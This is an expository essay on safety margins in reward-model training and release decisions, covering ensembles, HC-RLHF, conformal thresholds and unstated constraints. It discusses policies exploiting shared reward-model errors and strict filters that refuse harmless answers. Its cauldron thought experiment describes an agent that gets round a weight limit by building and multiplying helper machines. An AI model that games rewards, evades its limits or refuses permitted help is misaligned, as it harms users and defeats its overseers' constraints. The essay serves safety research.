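Averaging an ensemble of reward models reduces only the errors that its members don't share. If a single model's errors have the same variance as the true scores, half of any gain is real. Averaging ten such models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a tenth, and about 91% of the gain is real. If half of the error variance is shared, the figure is only 65%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%. Disagreement among the models also reflects only the errors they don't share.

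Now suppose all ten models give +1 to a neatly formatted list that contains the wrong dose of the blood thinner, because the people who made the comparisons liked lists and did not check doses. The variance is zero, so the penalty is zero for any λ. The mean, the minimum and the exact formula all give +1, whatever the value of β. The imaginary adversary can't lower the score, because it can only shift weight between the models' scores, which are identical.

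A variance penalty can even steer training towards bad answers that every reward model overrates. Suppose eight of ten models overrate one bad answer and all ten overrate another. The penalty lowers the first answer's score because the models disagree about it, but leaves the second at the top, so the policy can keep exploiting the error that all ten models share.

Eisenstein and colleagues offer an explanation for the shared errors. Earlier research had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad cases but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move a policy far from that data, where all the ensemble's members make the same extrapolation errors.

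### More varied ensembles

One remedy is to make the members more different. Separate pretraining helped in the experiments above, but it takes a lot of compute. Other ensembles need less because their members share most of one network and vary only a small part. According to a short overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), varying small adapters inside the network prevents more exploitation of errors than varying only the output layer. Averaging the members' parameters into a single model may make the scores more robust, but it leaves no disagreement from which to calculate a penalty.

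Reward models that are built differently can still make similar errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about models that differ in random seed and models that differ in type. It cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found that the uncertainty estimates from an ensemble of reward models were only weakly related to the actual errors. They attributed this partly to the members starting from the same pretrained model.

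Ensemble members can also learn from different data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies this to DPO with a method called PEPO, which splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each. PEPO then gives each answer the lowest probability any policy assigns it, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The following example leaves out a correction factor in the full method.

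| | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Policy 2 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Lowest | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| After rescaling | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Neither policy thinks Y is terrible, so Y wins, although each of the other answers is one policy's favourite.

Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs comparisons covering only the good answers, much like the guarantees for pessimism in offline learning. In their experiments, ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then deteriorated, while PEPO levelled off. PEPO's answers beat those of the initial model 76.1% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The better of two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization reached 70.7% and 82.8%.

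The proof covers only problems small enough to list every question and answer in a table. Even with ten questions, ten answers and 95% confidence, it requires 35 policies. The experiments needed only two or three, and adding more made some models worse because each policy then learned from less data. So the proof supports the general idea, but the evidence that PEPO works on real language models comes from the experiments. Separate subsets also can't remove an error present in all the data. If none of the people who compared answers checked the doses, every policy will learn to ignore them.

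*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training, including DPO, can make a policy exploit reward errors more when it later trains on new answers. The paper disputes the common assumption that a policy kept closer to its reference will be safer in that later stage.

### Measuring doubt without an ensemble

Training and running several large reward models takes a lot of memory and computing time, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single model. One way to do this is with a Bayesian last layer. A reward model converts each answer into a set of numbers called features, and its last layer multiplies them by weights and adds up the results to get a score. The Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution for the weights, which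 gives a normal distribution for each score and makes the Gaussian rule exact.

A single feature, the number of items in a list, shows what this can and can't do. Suppose the comparisons contain lists of up to three items and suggest that each item adds 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A list of x items then scores 0.5x with a variance of 0.01x². With β at 1, the penalised score is

0.5x − 0.005x²

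which is highest at 50 items. The uncertainty does grow with the length of the list, but far too slowly, because the model assumes that the fourth item and the fortieth are worth as much as the first. The calculation includes doubt about the weight but not about that assumption. Eisenstein and colleagues make a related objection to methods that calculate uncertainty analytically. Such methods account for the limited number of comparisons but not for flaws in the features that the model acquired in pretraining.

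Another approach is to penalise unfamiliarity directly. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each answer into features that help predict human preferences and discards as much of the rest as it can. They then measure how far a new answer is from the typical answers of the initial policy. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts in standard deviations and allows for correlations between features. The policy maximizes

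score − γ · distance

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. If familiar lists have three items on average with a standard deviation of 1, a list of ten items is at a distance of 7. With γ at 0.6, each item beyond the third adds 0.5 points and costs 0.6, so the best list has three items instead of 50. The researchers prove that, within InfoRM's features, this penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism.

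They tested the method on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and asked GPT-4 to compare the answers. On questions about helpfulness, a Llama 2 model trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty did better than the same model trained with any of the three ensemble rules.

| Ensemble rule | InfoRM with penalty wins | Tie | Ensemble wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50.9% | 35.5% | 13.6% |
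| Minimum | 45.5% | 37.8% | 16.7% |
| Variance rule | 50.3% | 33.8% | 15.9% |

The advantage was smaller in other settings. On harmlessness questions with a Qwen model, InfoRM without the distance penalty won 29.7% of comparisons against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and lost 37.8%. With the distance penalty, it won more often than it lost.

In these experiments, answers that exploited the reward model (again identified by GPT-4) were usually far from the familiar ones. Miao and colleagues did not see this pattern in ordinary reward models, so developers can't simply add the distance penalty to a model they already have. The penalty also measures distance rather than error, so it applies to unusually good answers and misses bad answers of a familiar kind. And because InfoRM is designed to discard whatever does not help predict the comparisons, it may discard the dose. The distance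 between a list with the wrong dose and one with the right dose would then be zero.

### Calibration

Engineers can subtract one force from another because both are measured in kilonewtons. To subtract uncertainty from a reward score in the same way, developers need the uncertainty to be calibrated, meaning that its stated size matches the size of the actual errors. Suppose the ten reward models' scores for the blood thinner answer have a standard deviation of 0.84, but their real errors on such answers are twice as large. The correct variance is then four times as large, so at β = 1 the Gaussian rule should give −0.82 instead of 0.24, and an answer that looked acceptable should be rejected.

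Calibration can fail because reward scores have no true zero. One model may score every answer to a question four points higher than another. The variance between their scores would then indicate serious doubt where there is none, and the minimum would almost always come from the lower-scoring model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a training term that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, also treats such a correction as crucial but often overlooked.

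The labels can also cause problems. If 51% of people prefer one answer in one pair and 99% in another, the usual method may record only which answer won in each. Hahami and colleagues suggest keeping the percentages and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted and actual outcome. This should make the predicted preferences more accurate, but a model can correctly predict an even split and still be uncertain, or wrong, about the reason for it.

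If the estimated uncertainty is too small by the same factor everywhere, developers can compensate by increasing λ. Hahami and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the variance rule's success. No single λ can compensate if the factor varies. Suppose the standard deviation is right for familiar answers but ten times too small for unfamiliar ones. Because the penalty depends on the variance, the unfamiliar answers need a λ 100 times as large, which would make the penalty on familiar answers far too high. And if the models agree completely on a wrong answer, no value of λ will produce a penalty.

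The hospital would have to know the reward model's real errors to find out how the factor varies. It could ask pharmacists to grade some of the answers in the original comparisons, but good calibration on those answers is only weak evidence of good calibration on the answers the policy writes after training. The pharmacists would need to grade those too, and again after each further round of training, because changing the penalty changes which answers the policy writes.

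## Conservative thresholds and tests before acceptance

Constraint tightening, pessimism and uncertainty penalties all change the problem the optimizer solves. The hospital can also keep a reserve later, when it decides whether to accept the finished model. It could test the model on new questions and set a conservative threshold, installing the model only if its answers are clearly safer than the limit requires. The optimizer's curse affects this test less, because training can't favour policies that happen to look good on questions it never used.

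### Separate scores for help and harm

Both kinds of margin need a limit on harm. A single reward model mixes harm with everything else people like or dislike in an answer, so it doesn't provide one. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked crowdworkers to rank the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings.

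The cost model also learned from the safety labels, which pushed scores above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones. Rankings alone would not set this boundary, because scores learned from them are only meaningful relative to each other.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain that this is hard to train for, because the limit would apply to every answer the model could possibly give. Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

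average cost + d ≤ 0

If d is 0.5, the average cost has to be −0.5 or lower. The parameter d is meant to control how often harmful answers occur, but it works like the margin in constraint tightening. Training enforces the limit with an adjustable penalty, as many constrained algorithms do.

After three rounds of the method on Alpaca-7B, a small language model, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation prompts. Human judges also found the answers more helpful. Seven versions with a fixed penalty, ranging from 0.01 to 100, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness less well. But the method does not give a confidence level for the average cost being within the limit.

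### A test on held-out data

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a level of confidence. Their method, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train a policy on the training set, against a stricter limit than the real one.
3. Let the policy answer the test prompts, and score the answers with the cost model.
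4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If it is zero or less, return the policy. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The bound comes from Student's t-test:

upper bound = m + t · s/√n

where m is the average cost of the n tested answers, s is their standard deviation, and t depends on the confidence level and slightly on n. At 95% confidence, t is about 1.65 for large samples. Suppose the hospital's model has an average cost of −0.10 in the test, with a standard deviation of 1.

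| | 400 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Margin added | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Upper bound | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The answers are equally harmless on average in both columns, but 100 of them are too few to show it. The hospital can use a smaller margin if it collects more data. With these figures, about 273 answers would be just enough to pass.

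A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmful. If the true average is −0.10, the model has about a 64% chance of passing a test with 400 answers and about a 25% chance with 100. The hospital would need roughly 1,100 answers to raise that chance to 95%.

In the proof, "no solution found" counts as a safe result. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the user might then go back to a base model, but this is safe only if the base model is safe. Alpaca-7B would be a poor fallback because it gave harmful answers to more than half of the evaluation prompts in *Safe RLHF*.

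### Why training aims at a stricter limit

An optimizer tends to use up whatever limit it has. If the hospital trained the model against a limit of zero, its true average cost would probably end up close to zero, and a model with an average of exactly zero passes the test only 5% of the time. Training also compares many versions of the policy on the same prompts, which brings in the optimizer's curse. Chittepu and colleagues allow for both problems by inflating the cost during training. The policy has to satisfy

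average cost + K · s ≤ 0

K = 4 · t/√B + 2 · t/√n

where B is the number of answers in each training step and n the number in the final test. The researchers used 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence. If each training step used 128 answers, K would be about 0.50, and the final test would add only 0.02 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 1, training would therefore aim for an average cost of −0.50, although −0.02 would be enough to pass. Most of this margin covers the noise in small training batches.

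The researchers chose the multipliers 4 and 2 because they worked well in experiments. The guarantee comes entirely from the final test, so the proof doesn't depend on these values. The hospital may waste a training run on a model that fails if the multipliers are too small, or get a less helpful model than it could have had if they are too large.

### Results on three language models

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. By the cost model's scores, all three gave fewer harmful answers after HC-RLHF than after Safe RLHF. For the two larger models, the researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to compare the answers to 100 new prompts.

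| HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

They report a similar trend for the smallest model. The advantage in helpfulness is fairly clear, but the one in harmlessness is less certain. With 100 prompts, a harmlessness gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen.

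To check the guarantee, they ran the method 30 times on the smallest model, with 1,000 resampled training examples per run. It never returned an unsafe model. Thirty successes are just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below the promised 10%. However, every candidate passed the method's test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test would reject an unsafe one.

Another experiment used limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with one Llama model trained per method at each limit. The Safe RLHF models exceeded the two strictest limits, while the HC-RLHF models met all five. These results fit the idea that a margin matters most where the limit is hard to meet, but one run per method at each limit is little evidence.

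### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the average cost, as scored by the cost model, of one policy's answers to prompts like those in the test. It doesn't cover individual answers, other policies, different kinds of prompts, or harms that the cost model misses.

A model can have an acceptable average cost and still cause rare disasters. Such disasters can also invalidate the t-test, which assumes that the average of the sampled costs is roughly normally distributed. Suppose one answer in 1,000 recommends a fatal dose and has a cost of 200, while the others average −0.10. The true average is then +0.10, so the model is unsafe. But a sample of 400 answers has a 67% chance of containing no fatal recommendation, and the model would pass about 43% of the time, although the test is meant to pass unsafe models at most 5% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the normality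 assumption, but for costs between −5 and 5, a test based on it would need about 15,000 answers to pass a model with an average of −0.10.

The guarantee is also limited to a single test. If the hospital keeps retraining after failures and reuses the same prompts, an unsafe model will eventually pass by luck, and training may start to adapt to those prompts.

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users' prompts may change after release. Harmful requests may become more common, or people may rephrase them to get past the safeguards. The proof assumes that neither happens.

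The cost model may be the weakest part. Training has already favored answers that this model scores low, and the test uses the same model, so testing on new prompts doesn't reveal the scoring errors that the policy has learned to exploit. The zero point is also doubtful because Chittepu and colleagues, unlike Dai and colleagues, trained their cost model on rankings alone, which don't determine where harmless answers end and harmful ones begin. An average score below zero may therefore not show that the answers are harmless on average.

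The hospital could avoid both problems by having pharmacists grade the test answers. If they found no harmful answer among 299, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the model's answers to such questions are harmful, by the pharmacists' standards. This would be more expensive than running a cost model, but the policy has had no opportunity to exploit the pharmacists' mistakes.

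### Changing the cost model or the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, attribute some of the errors in Safe RLHF's cost model to rankings. When people compare two harmless answers, they have to rank one as more harmful, which can push its score above zero. Five answers produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer is that you can't without a lockpick. Safe RLHF's cost model gave this harmless answer a score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues' model, trained only on labels of harmful and harmless, gave it 0.05.

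Their labels also include a margin, because they mark an answer as unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user intended.

They also replace the adjustable fine with a fixed one that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, a fine of 1,000 points per unit of excess keeps the excess at or below 0.01, because the fine for a larger excess would outweigh any possible gain in reward. Lowering the limit by 0.01 would keep the average cost within the original limit. Their experiments use a moderate fine that isn't derived from the size of the rewards, so the theorem behind this bound doesn't fully cover them. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible policy, an assumption that HC-RLHF's test doesn't make. In the experiments, human evaluators preferred the resulting answers in about 60% of comparisons.

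Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that limiting the average cost is itself a weakness. Their method, RAD, compares the full distribution of costs with that of a reference policy. It lines up both policies' costs from lowest to highest, adds up the improvements and requires a minimum total. They report that RAD's answers are less harmful than Safe RLHF's and similarly helpful.

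The simplest version of this rule ignores places where the new policy is worse. If the reference policy's four costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the new policy's are −3, −2, −1 and 10, the improvements count as 4, 4, 4 and 0. The average improvement is 3, even though the worst answer's cost rises from 4 to 10. The researchers also propose giving more weight to the highest costs. With all the weight on the worst quarter, the improvement here would be zero.

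### Choosing among answers after training

Some methods leave the model unchanged and control which answers reach the user. LARA, from Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, generates several answers and picks the one with the highest

reward − λ · cost

LARA uses a small set of prompts to find the λ at which the average cost just meets the limit. For Llama 3.2-3B, this λ was 0.6. In the paper's tests, LARA balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better.

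The calibrated λ leaves no margin because it puts the estimated average cost exactly on the limit. The satellite design that broke its limits about half the time had no margin either. The researchers suggest repeating the calibration on resampled prompts and using one of the higher resulting values of λ, but they have not analysed how much protection this gives.

Their evaluation also casts some doubt on language models as judges. Across methods, GPT-4o mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from separate reward and cost models. GPT-4o mini's two ratings seem to have partly measured the same quality, which may also have affected the comparison between HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF.

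Conformal risk control sets the threshold of a filter using past cases. Suppose the hospital's system shows an answer only if a confidence score exceeds a threshold, and the hospital wants it to show a wrong answer to at most 5% of questions. Pharmacists first check the model's answers to n sample questions. The hospital then picks the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers shown + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 5%

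*CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, gives the general theorem. The margin is the 1 added by assuming that the system is certain to get the next question wrong.

| Sample questions | Wrong answers allowed | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 0% |
| 99 | 4 | 4.0% |
| 999 | 49 | 4.9% |

With fewer than 19 questions, no threshold satisfies the formula, so the system would have to withhold every answer. This margin shrinks faster than the t-test's because the guarantee is weaker. The error rate stays within 5% on average over the samples the hospital might have drawn, but an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too low. To be 95% confident that one threshold chosen in advance keeps the error rate within 5%, the hospital could allow only one wrong answer in 99 questions instead of four.

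*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses the method to limit a measure of safety without access to the inside of the language models. However, the method assumes that new questions resemble the sample. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) carried thresholds over from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate was above the target. The filtered answers missed the target in 14 of them. Failures can also add up in systems with several stages. If each of three stages can fail on 5% of questions, the whole system could fail on as many as 15%. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) describes this problem as an open question.

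### Precaution in release decisions

AI developers also use conservative thresholds when they decide how to release a model. In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution, according to the system card published with the model. This is a margin on a decision because it affects the safeguards around the model, not its training objective. As in the test with 100 answers, uncertainty counts against the model. But the test's margin is 0.17, calculated from the data and the chosen confidence level. A precautionary classification rests on judgement and has no comparable number, so outsiders can't easily tell how cautious it is.

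### The cost of strict thresholds

A stricter threshold can reject good answers along with bad ones. In the last round of *Safe RLHF*, the cost model correctly classified about 86% of answers as harmful or harmless. Suppose the hospital used a filter that was equally accurate on both kinds of answer, and 20 of every 1,000 answers were harmful. The filter would stop about 17 harmful answers and 137 harmless ones, or about eight harmless answers for every harmful one.

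Even a perfect filter has a cost. If a model is wrong more often than the target allows, Kotte shows that it must withhold at least

(error rate − target) / (1 − target)

of its answers to meet the target among those it gives. In his tests, a model with 72 billion parameters made errors at a rate of 24% when picking out names in news text. To reach 10%, it would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers. A model with 3 billion parameters had an error rate of 42% and would have to withhold at least 35.6%. On two sets of general knowledge questions, the minimum averaged 57.8% across five models. These figures assume a score that identifies the worst answers perfectly, so real filters have to withhold more.

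Withholding part of an answer has a similar drawback. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that filters which remove doubtful claims often leave answers incomplete or unhelpful. Past a certain point, extra strictness may also add little safety. In the LARA experiments, raising λ from 0.6 to 2.0 for Llama 3.2-3B made the answers less helpful and only marginally less harmful.

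A refusal can endanger the hospital's patients. A patient who has missed a dose of a blood thinner and gets no answer may take two doses the next day, or none. As with iron intake, both too much caution and too little can do harm, so the hospital can't assume that a stricter threshold is safer. A cost model trained to detect harmful text would probably still score the refusal as harmless.

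## Why a margin needs a stated constraint

The hospital can be ignorant of a limit in several ways, and a margin helps with some of them much more than with others.

A hospital may count the seconds that a robot spends within a metre of patients without knowing exactly how many seconds they tolerate. If a survey suggests 25 seconds with a standard error of 3, the hospital can subtract 1.645 standard errors and set the limit at about 20 seconds. Engineers routinely do the same for the strength of a beam, which is also an uncertain limit.

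The hospital may also not know which quantity to limit. Patients complain about the robot, but nobody can tell whether they mind how long it stays near them, how fast it passes or how often it passes. A margin on one of these can make another worse, because a robot that has to spend fewer seconds near patients may speed up. The hospital could limit all three, each with its own margin, which works if the quantity that matters is among them.

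Some limits are well known but missing from the optimization problem. Every nurse knows that a hospital robot should keep to walking pace near patients. The nurses could name the harm, measure the speed and say that slower is safer, but nobody has written any of this down for the optimizer.

Other limits have never occurred to anyone. Suppose the robot's wheels carry bacteria from an isolation ward to a surgical one. Until somebody realizes this, the hospital can't name the failure or measure what leads to it.

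The following table applies the five conditions for a well-set margin to each case.

| | Value uncertain | Form uncertain | Known but not stated | Not thought of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has named the failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| People can measure the quantity | Yes | Not until they know which it is | Yes | No |
| They know the safe direction | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| There is a record of errors | Often | Rarely | Sometimes | No |
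| The load does not seek the weak point | No, but a larger margin can allow for it | No | No | No, if crossing the limit raises the score |

Once the hospital states the walking-pace limit, that case becomes like the first, and it becomes possible to set a margin. Some methods try to infer such limits from how people behave.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that people can't set a margin for an unstated constraint has five premises:

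1. A margin is a distance along some quantity.
2. People have to know which direction along that quantity is safe.
3. They need a record of errors to choose the margin's size.
4. The optimizer must not gain by using up what the margin protects.
5. An unstated constraint supplies none of these.

A margin is a distance from a limit, so it needs a stated limit. Many precautions don't involve a distance, although people sometimes call them margins too. Hansson describes the Swedish plan for nuclear waste, which puts the waste in copper canisters, surrounds them with clay and buries them deep in rock. If the copper fails for a reason that nobody included in the calculations, the clay may still hold the waste. Hansson treats such barriers separately from safety factors, and whether they or other kinds of protection could work without a stated limit remains an open question here.

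Doing less can satisfy some unstated limits and violate others, whereas toxicologists assume that a smaller dose is never more dangerous. A slower hospital robot is less likely to injure anyone and probably disturbs fewer patients, but it takes longer to bring an urgent drug and may block a corridor during an evacuation. Moving less may be a good guess for most limits, but people can't check that guess for limits they haven't thought of.

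A safety factor can protect against a mechanism that nobody can name any more. Engineers adjusted some factors little by little, and the reasons sometimes got lost. Clausen and Cantwell compare this history to a blindfolded search for the highest point in a hilly landscape, in which the walker responds to the slope at each step and then forgets the earlier steps. If infections rose whenever the robot worked long shifts, the hospital could shorten the shifts without knowing about the wheels. It would still need to notice the infections. Its experience would also have to come from robots that behave like the new one, but an optimizer tends to produce plans unlike those on record.

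The premise that the optimizer must have nothing to gain from using up the reserve is too strong. The delivery program would gain by using the charge that the hospital holds back, but the stated limit stops it. A margin therefore needs either an optimizer with nothing to gain or a constraint that binds it. An unstated limit doesn't bind the optimizer, so the margin holds only if crossing the limit doesn't raise the score.

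A limit that nobody has thought of is not supplied at all. The nurses know the walking-pace rule, so it is missing only from the problem the optimizer solves. An AI system that has learned from human writing may know the rule too.

### Ten units and three needs

This example shows how a margin on a stated constraint affects an unstated one. A system has 10 units of a resource to divide among performance, a stated safety need of at least 2 units, and an unstated need of at least 1 unit.

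| | Performance | Stated need | Unstated need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer, stated requirement 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Maximizer, stated requirement 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent that stops at 7, stated requirement 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent that stops at 7, stated requirement 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The maximizer allocates exactly the required amount to the stated need and the rest to performance. Doubling the requirement, a safety factor of 2, reduces performance by two units and still leaves the unstated need with nothing. No larger factor would help, since even a requirement of 10 would put all 10 units into the stated need. If the designers had stated both needs, the maximizer would have allocated 7 units to performance, 2 to the first need and 1 to the second, reducing performance by one unit instead of two.

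The second agent stops when performance reaches 7 and leaves the remaining units for the unstated need. With the original stated requirement of 2, one unit remains, which is just enough. If the designers become more cautious and raise the stated requirement to 3, the agent still stops at 7, so nothing remains for the unstated need. In general, a stated requirement of m leaves 3 − m units for the unstated need, which is too little when m is above 2.

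In this case the margin makes the system less safe, because it uses up the slack that had protected the unstated need. The designers could have avoided this by also lowering the target to 6, which gives 6, 3 and 1. But they would have had to know that the unstated need depended on the unused unit.

### When omissions become costly

The ten-unit example assumes that all three uses compete for one resource. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, examines this kind of competition in general. Its first theorem shows that if the optimization converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. This doesn't settle whether people are worse off, because the minimum may be tolerable. A second theorem addresses that question. It uses the same shared resources and kind of proxy, and assumes that people always prefer more of each attribute, that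 the proxy never changes, and that the optimizer eventually pushes the proxy as high as possible.

Let U(s) be the value of a state s to people, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that the state is possible. The theorem concerns the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every level u, then optimizing any such proxy eventually takes people below any level of value you name, as long as at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Loosely, compactness here means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or bad. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

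Compactness is plausible where returns diminish. It is sufficient that each attribute adds less and less value for the resources it takes as there is more of it. As the other attributes grow scarce, they become too valuable to keep sacrificing, but the proxy doesn't count them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a content recommendation system. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, the optimizer keeps the two attributes in each pair equal, and no attribute can fall below zero.

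| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together. The true value peaks at 20 and then falls below where it started, while the proxy keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the final result was a loss whichever two attributes the proxy included.

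A margin on a stated constraint doesn't remove any of the theorem's assumptions. Suppose the designers required engagement of at least 3, then raised the minimum to 5 for safety. In the last row, engagement is already above 7, so the optimizer would end at the same point. Even if the higher minimum changed the result, the optimizer could still raise the proxy by taking resources from diversity and well-being.

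The assumptions exclude some favourable cases. If the robot needs clear corridors to drive fast, it has a reason to keep them clear, which also helps patients on crutches. The theorem is also about what happens eventually, and a weak optimizer may stop near the second row. It also assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under further assumptions, people can keep gaining if they revise the proxy often enough or if the optimizer holds the omitted attributes constant. They acknowledge that holding these attributes constant is hard when they are numerous and unknown.

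### The cauldron

People who discover a missing limit can add it to the problem, but a thought experiment based on the sorcerer's apprentice suggests that this may not be enough for a very capable system. In it, someone asks an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. The agent's score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so the agent floods the workshop.

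The designers respond with a new constraint that forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms in total. The agent then moves less than 50 kilograms to build a second machine. That machine builds others, and together they flood the workshop.

A safety factor of 2 would lower the limit to 25 kilograms. This margin has a unit, a safe direction and a definite size, but the agent can get around it by building a lighter machine. The designers limited how much mass the agent itself moves because that normally determines how much water it can spill, but this is no longer true once the agent can delegate the work.

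They could also change the score to 1 if the cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Extra water would then earn nothing, but the agent could still raise its expected score by making it more likely that the cauldron holds four buckets. If one agent has a 99.9% chance of filling the cauldron and a crowd of agents has a 99.99% chance, the agent still does better by building the crowd. The agent that stops at 7 in the ten-unit example could have the same weakness. If it were unsure whether seven units would deliver the required performance, it might take the last unit as insurance.

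This example is hypothetical and depends on the agent's ability to build other agents. A hospital robot without that ability would obey a weight limit in the ordinary way. The example supports the claim that the more ways a system has to reach its goal, the less a limit on one of those ways lets people infer about the others.

### Do safety factors protect against the unknown?

Engineers have a serious objection to the whole argument. Hansson reports that unknown failure mechanisms are among the things safety factors are standardly meant to compensate for. If a factor of 2 can protect a bridge against a failure that nobody has identified, a margin on a stated constraint might also protect patients against an unstated harm.

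Hansson doesn't give an example of a factor that did this, but one is easy to imagine. Suppose an engineer who has never heard of fatigue doubles the cross-section of an iron rod to guard against heavy loads. This halves the stress in the rod. Fatigue cracks grow more slowly at lower stress, so the rod also lasts longer under repeated loads. The margin protects against fatigue as well as overload because both depend on stress. Similarly, shorter shifts for the robot would reduce infections because its wheels would make fewer trips between the wards.

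Extra strength is much less useful against a failure with a different cause. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. The federal board that investigated found the bridge "well designed and built to resist safely all static forces" that designers usually considered (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*; passage reprinted in STRUCTURE magazine, 2022). It attributed the failure to excessive oscillation. The force of the wind was a poor guide to this danger, since observers had seen oscillations of 48 inches in winds of only 3 to 4 miles per hour (STRUCTURE magazine, 2018).

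The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* gives torsional flutter as the main explanation for the collapse, though experts still disagree about the details. The deck twisted slightly in the wind, which changed the flow of air around it. The swirling air then pushed in time with the deck's movement, so each twist led to a larger one.

A static safety factor does little against motion that grows this way. Suppose each twist is 5% larger than the one before, and the deck breaks at a certain angle. A deck that could survive twice that angle would last only about 14 more twists. At 16 twists a minute, the rate observers recorded for the bridge's earlier oscillations, those 14 twists would take less than a minute.

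More stiffness would probably have saved the bridge. Girders only 8 feet deep stiffened the deck, whereas an earlier design by the engineer Clark Eldridge had a truss 25 feet deep. WSDOT reports that leading bridge engineers who studied his design believe a bridge built to it would still be standing. Designers in the 1930s thought such trusses mainly protected against movement from traffic and temperature, so Eldridge's truss would have protected against flutter by accident.

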